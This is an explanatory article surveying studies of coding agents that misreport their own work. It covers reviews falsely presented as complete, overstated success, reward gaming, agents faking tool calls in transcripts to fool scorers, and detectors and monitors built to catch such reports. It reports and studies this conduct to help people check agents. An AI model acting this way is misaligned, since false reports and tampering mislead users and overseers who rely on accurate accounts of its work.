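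Even when a model opens a file, it may not check what the file says. In some runs, the researchers gave a model only one of the defective proofs and asked for the usual sign-off. The models that approved it had corrected the faulty step when restating it, without mentioning the change, which made the argument valid. They also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page. If so, fluency in mathematics made the error harder to notice, because a reader who knew less about such proofs would have had no standard version to substitute.

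### Handing the reading to other agents

Some coding agents can start subagents, additional copies of a model that do part of the work and report back. Claude Sonnet 5 did this on its own initiative in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. When their reviews were incomplete, the two models made explicit false claims less often if they had delegated (56%) than if they hadn't (74%). But the models chose when to delegate and did so more on some tasks than on others, so the difference may be due to the tasks.

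The researchers therefore ran an experiment with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. Half of the 1,200 runs included an instruction to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and the other half an instruction not to. Everything else was the same.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched (average) | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read (average) | 67.0% | 87.3% |
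| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading messages among these | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |

Delegation made the reviews much better. It also reduced the total number of misleading messages by a third, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when files remained unread, the agents were less likely to disclose it. This change came from the Claude models. Fable 5's nondisclosure rate, for instance, rose from 65% to 100%, while the GPT-5.6 models' rate was above 90% with or without delegation.

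Delegation turned many of the incomplete reviews into complete ones, so the two sets of incomplete reviews are somewhat different. Only six were left for Claude Opus 5. One plausible reason for the lower honesty is that a coordinating agent doesn't see which files its subagents opened unless they mention it. It has to rely on their reports, and if those are no better than the ones in the main test, it repeats their errors and adds its own.

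In both model families, the more capable models were about as likely as the weaker ones to present an incomplete review as complete.

### Gaming the reward, or learning the wrong goal

Both causes that Smyth and colleagues suggest for false reports could apply to these reviews. One, which they call specification gaming, is that agents exploit graders who can't see the work. Such a grader may even rate a review with an honest list of gaps below one that claims to be complete, in which case training penalises honesty.

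The other explanation, goal misgeneralisation, is that agents learned the wrong goal from tasks that were too easy. For example, an agent that has only reviewed folders of five files may have learned to open a handful of files and then write that it has read everything. Nobody would notice until the agent had to review a folder of 240 files.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If agents exploit graders who can't see the work, developers should let the graders see it. If agents learned the wrong goal from easy tasks, inspecting those tasks more closely wouldn't help, and training would have to include jobs long enough that agents sometimes try to skip part of them. The available evidence fits both explanations. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating is concentrated on the hardest tasks, as either explanation would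 predict.

Reading transcripts is a less reliable way to grade agents if the agents can tamper with them. METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

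Before releasing the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI had tried to reduce false reports by rewarding models for admitting that they couldn't do impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models' messages were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, with an explicit false claim in 48.4%. We can't tell from these figures whether the training helped, since there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare. The reviews were also long rather than impossible, so training a model to admit that a tool is broken may not have taught it to admit that it stopped reading.

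### How far the figures apply

The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding, with large collections, nested folders and defects spread over several files. Simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore describe agents on long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower on short ones. They tried out their designs mainly on Claude Opus, which might have biased the results against Anthropic's models, but Claude Opus 5 still had the lowest rate of misleading messages.

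The study uses only five tasks, and running each one 20 times per model makes the results for those tasks more precise but not more representative. The researchers keep the files private to prevent future models from training on them, so other groups need permission to repeat the study exactly.

Using a model as the judge is less of a concern here than it was for false refunds. Advani's judges had to determine whether an agent had succeeded, and a confident message could mislead them. In OverclaimBench, a program had already established that the review was incomplete, so the judge only had to classify what the agent had claimed. The researchers had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a message was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. The judge could still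 be consistently wrong, but most of the published examples are clear enough for readers to decide for themselves.

The behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. In 679 cases (10.3%) in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, an agent misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, though it had reported otherwise. Complaints can't show how common this is, because people don't usually write about sessions that went well.

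*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a better idea of how often agents oversell their work in real use. A model judge found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Zhang's organisation, Transluce. These rates are far below the 36% of OverclaimBench runs with an explicit false claim, but Zhang counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. A false claim to have read a single file in an otherwise careful review would often meet neither condition.

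## Work reports in everyday software development, and how people can check them

Zhang's low rates covered only severe overselling. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used a much broader criterion in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim about an agent's own work unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the transcript supports. They found at least one such claim in 162 of 435 work reports from real programming sessions (37.24%).

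The reports come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers chose to log. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. One researcher compared each report with the transcript up to that point, and another checked the results. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

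The researchers say this is not an estimate for the whole collection. Developers who publish their logs are probably early adopters, and the sample includes no private company code. The true share among these reports could also be higher, because the researchers did not count claims they couldn't settle from the transcript.

### A database fix that fixed nothing

In one SWE-chat session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged the agent, it reread the routine and found that the routine threw away every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

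The agent had made the code edit it described, so checking for that edit would have found nothing wrong. Its mistake was to treat the edit as proof that the tables would exist. Listing the tables after a restart would have exposed the problem.

Most of the false or unsupported claims that agents later admitted to were of this general kind. Yang and colleagues classified 339 of them:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
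|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line of output that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for silence without a test that isolated it |
| Evidence about the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

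The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The shares also depend on how the researchers found the claims, because they included only those that a user objected to and the agent conceded were wrong. Users are likely to notice when a fix doesn't work but may never notice a wrong explanation of why something works.

Users needed an average of 4.3 more turns to deal with such a problem (median 3). The agents' recorded response and running time averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6), not counting the time users spent reading and typing. An honest report would have saved only part of this effort, because much of it went into finishing or repairing the software. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions.

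### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including SWE-chat, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to find cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done, then ran a second pass to remove cases that the conversation didn't support. In 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 cases, the agent had misreported its own work.

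That figure is a share of complaints, not of reports, so it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without comment. Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share about misreported work grew. This may be partly because command-line agents accounted for more of the later sessions and misreported their work in a larger share of cases (26.7%, against 20.4% for agents inside code editors). Within each type of tool, the increase was not statistically significant.

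Agents rarely corrected themselves. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.33% of cases. Of those resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself without being asked. An agent gets no error message when it writes a false sentence in a report, but a badly formed command often produces immediate feedback. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher self-correction rate for such commands, about 20%, to this feedback.

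*Babysitting AI Agents* also relied on volunteers, in this case people who chose to describe their experiences on Reddit. It searched 163,487 posts and found 4,367 that described an agent mishandling a task. The study used these posts to find out what can go wrong and did not try to estimate how often it does. Yang and colleagues' random sample is the best evidence of how common false reports are in ordinary use, because it could include a report that nobody had complained about.

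### Why confident reports need closer checking

A developer who delegates a long task often sees little of the work except the report. The report's tone is a poor guide to the work, since an agent can write "Done" just as easily after sending its changes to the wrong place. In one SWE-chat session, an agent said its fix was "already on that PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project), but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A second agent that resumed the work from this report would have started with false information about what the project contained.

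Reports that admit problems need less checking for false claims. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build and improve other agents. All nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, and in four of them the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. A reviewer with limited time should start with the reports that claim success, even if most of them are true.

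Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claims in 63% of the reports they sampled. The error rates they published for their automatic detector imply that about 480 of 2,356 individual claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. But a mostly sound report can still be wrong about the claim the reader acts on. If a developer is about to release a fix, correct statements about edited files don't make up for a false statement that the fix works.

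Checking also takes time. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users' present methods as tedious and manual, and notes that standard software tests may not suit the task or the user's expertise. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what an error would cost. Suppose a claim is false with probability *p*, a check takes *c* minutes and reveals a false claim with probability *d*, and an error that slips through costs an extra *L* minutes later. The check saves time on average if

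*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

With *p* = 0.2 and an assumed *d* of 0.8, a two-minute check is worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than 12.5 minutes. Few people would spend two minutes confirming that an agent had renamed a variable, but many would spend that long checking an agent's change before it reached paying customers. Yang and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to focus on claims that determine what they accept, merge, deploy or build on.

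Agents could also make checking quicker. In one case, a rebuilt plugin passed a short test with a stand-in for the real program, and an agent told its user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have said which test it ran and that start-up in the real program was still unchecked. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* recommends giving evidence that suits the work, for example by showing a web page as an image or summarising how a data-processing program handled missing values.

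A third objection is that machines can do the checking. They can do much of it, as proof checkers do in mathematics, but someone has to decide what they should check.

### The right object, the right condition and a lasting result

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested seven models on a data service with several storage sites. In one task, the agent had to copy a file to a particular site and confirm that it arrived. A separate program checked the site every three seconds until a 30-second deadline, and the agents could not see its results. With the service working normally, 33 of 56 copies arrived in time.

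Agents reported 21 of those 23 copies as complete. In 20 of the 21 cases, they had read something from the service first:

| What the agent had read | False reports |
|---|---|
| That nothing was at the target site | 6 |
| That the service had accepted the transfer job | 5 |
| That the file had arrived, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of a folder, which it mistook for the file | 4 |
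| Nothing | 1 |

The late arrivals are less serious, since many users would care only that the file got there. The other cases show why it isn't enough to know that an agent checked, because six agents had evidence against their own report and nine had looked at something that didn't answer the question.

Agents also claimed completion after 24 of the 33 successful copies, so the likelihood ratio of a claim is

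(24/33) / (21/23) ≈ 0.8

The file had arrived in time in 59% of all runs, but in only 53% of those where the agent claimed completion. Unlike the airline and robot agents, these agents claimed success slightly more often after failing than after succeeding. With so few runs, and seven models pooled, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the claims were plainly little help in telling success from failure.

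Anyone reviewing such a report should first check that the evidence is about the right thing. Some agents gave the storage service a site's ordinary name where it needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request but moved nothing. In the SWE-chat session with the "deployed and healthy" report, the health check was real, but it was for the version that the new one was meant to replace.

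The evidence must also match the condition the user cares about. An accepted transfer job shows only that a transfer may begin, so the file may not have arrived. In another SWE-chat session, an agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The new limit had no effect because the search page still requested only 100 results. Checking whether the user could see everything would have required running the search and counting the results, since the edited line showed only the new limit.

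Finally, the result has to last. In a second task, agents had to delete a file from every site. Checking the service once, when the agent reported completion, would have passed 9 of the 16 failed deletions but only 1 of the 23 failed copies. In *Incident-Arena*'s test with a recurring database fault, a second check would have exposed most of the false reports of a repair. On the ordinary version of that task, all 17 runs ended in a real repair and a correct report. The benchmark's main results include 782 failed runs in which a change held when the agent declared itself finished but was lost after a restart or when the fault's trigger recurred. A sensible way to check a repair to a running system is to restart the system, repeat the action that caused the trouble and look again later.

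### Software that checks reports

Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector to do some of this checking. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report, compare each one with the transcript and return a verdict with the relevant evidence. They tested it against the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
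|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

On the 2,356 claims in the test, FaithDetector missed about 60 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms, while the simple request missed about 195 and raised nearly 80. In one case, an agent's report described the list it had built as having "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when someone pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this mismatch, which the simple request missed.

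These results are much better than those of the model judges that missed false refunds, though the tasks and models were different. Comparing one claim at a time with the record may be easier than deciding whether a whole conversation succeeded. But the researchers scored the detector against their own labels, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. FaithDetector also uses only the transcript, so it can't detect that a database lacks a table if no command checked for it. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector might teach them to evade it.

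Another approach is to have a second company's model review the agent's work. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that reviewing every turn uses up a separate paid allowance, even when the turn is a status update or a refusal. The paper also reports repairing three faults that could make the review software itself record a false success.

Some software has the agent mark its own progress and uses the marker to decide whether to continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested such markers on τ²-bench by having models end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at least 90% of the time before they acted and at least 87% after they finished. In between, they chose the right tag only 6% to 12% of the time, and their errors were usually tags for a stage they had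 already passed.

Three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, did well at naming the current stage in the middle of a task but were right only 48% to 64% of the time at the end. All of their errors at the end named an earlier stage, so they were underreporting their progress. In a separate scripted test with nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, although the task was no closer to being finished.

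Wang and colleagues found the right tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulated service and reading its state. A developer could similarly show users a progress marker based on events such as a completed payment or a file's arrival, instead of asking the model. Wang and colleagues recommend checking agents' progress reports against independent records but did not test such a marker with users.

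Orzechowski and colleagues tested something similar. In a second set of runs, their monitoring program withheld the agent's completion report until it had detected the file at the right site. If the file didn't arrive, the program waited or called the agent again with the correct target. Of 112 copying runs, half with an artificial delay, 109 ended in an accepted completion, and later readings contradicted none of these. The other three ended with an explicit statement that the program could not verify the result. For the two models with recorded charges, spending on the model rose by between 5% and 17%.

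The program compared only the number of bytes in the file, as its operator had told it to, so a corrupted copy of the right size would have passed. Giving the agents the same information improved their work more than the accuracy of their reports. When the researchers told them the exact target, the deadline and the condition for success, the agents missed 8 targets instead of 23, but they still reported six of those eight as complete.

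### Developers' own audits

Developers also examine their agents' reports before releasing a model, and publish some of the results in system cards. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) is an online summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to this summary, a review of 886 sessions of internal use found that Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

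Digital Applied (2026) reports a more favourable result from the same card. In a test of how honestly models summarised their coding work, 4.6% of summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success on this test evidently doesn't extend to every kind of report, because in the file-reading tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 often did not disclose that its reviews were incomplete.

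Progress has not been steady either. In a later card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, which makes an accurate account of its actions more important.

These audits draw on records that outsiders rarely see, but the developer chooses the tests and what to publish. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so a failure it admits is stronger evidence than a low failure rate it reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

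### How well people catch false reports

None of these studies measured what proportion of false reports developers catch. The closest controlled evidence is Wen and colleagues' finding that training made models better at persuading hurried raters to accept wrong programs. But those raters judged programs rather than reports about them, and they could not question the model or spend a week using the program, as a developer could.

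Many false claims seem to pass without any recorded objection, judging by a rough comparison of the SWE-chat figures. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 complaints about misreported work, and the collection contributed 5,785 sessions to Tang and colleagues' study. Even if every complaint came from a different session, only about 21% of sessions would contain one. In the random sample, which took one report from each session, 37% of reports contained an unfaithful claim. Some of the unchallenged claims were probably too minor to mention, and developers may have quietly corrected others.

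*Babysitting AI Agents* also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of failures and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated an agent misreporting its own actions as both serious and hard to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type of failure, and their ratings are opinions rather than measured detection rates. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but they could only report failures they had noticed.

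Even less evidence exists about when people stop checking an agent's work. Many of the survey's participants said that misreporting would lead them to check the work by hand. One said they now read every change before accepting it, instead of trusting the agent's summary. The survey could not show how long such habits last.

Tang and colleagues found 0.051 complaints per user turn with command-line agents and 0.132 with agents inside code editors. The lower rate may mean that command-line agents made fewer mistakes, or that people missed more of them, since they tend to give these agents larger tasks and supervise them less closely. To find out, researchers could insert known false claims into otherwise accurate reports and see whether developers catch fewer of them after a long run of true reports.
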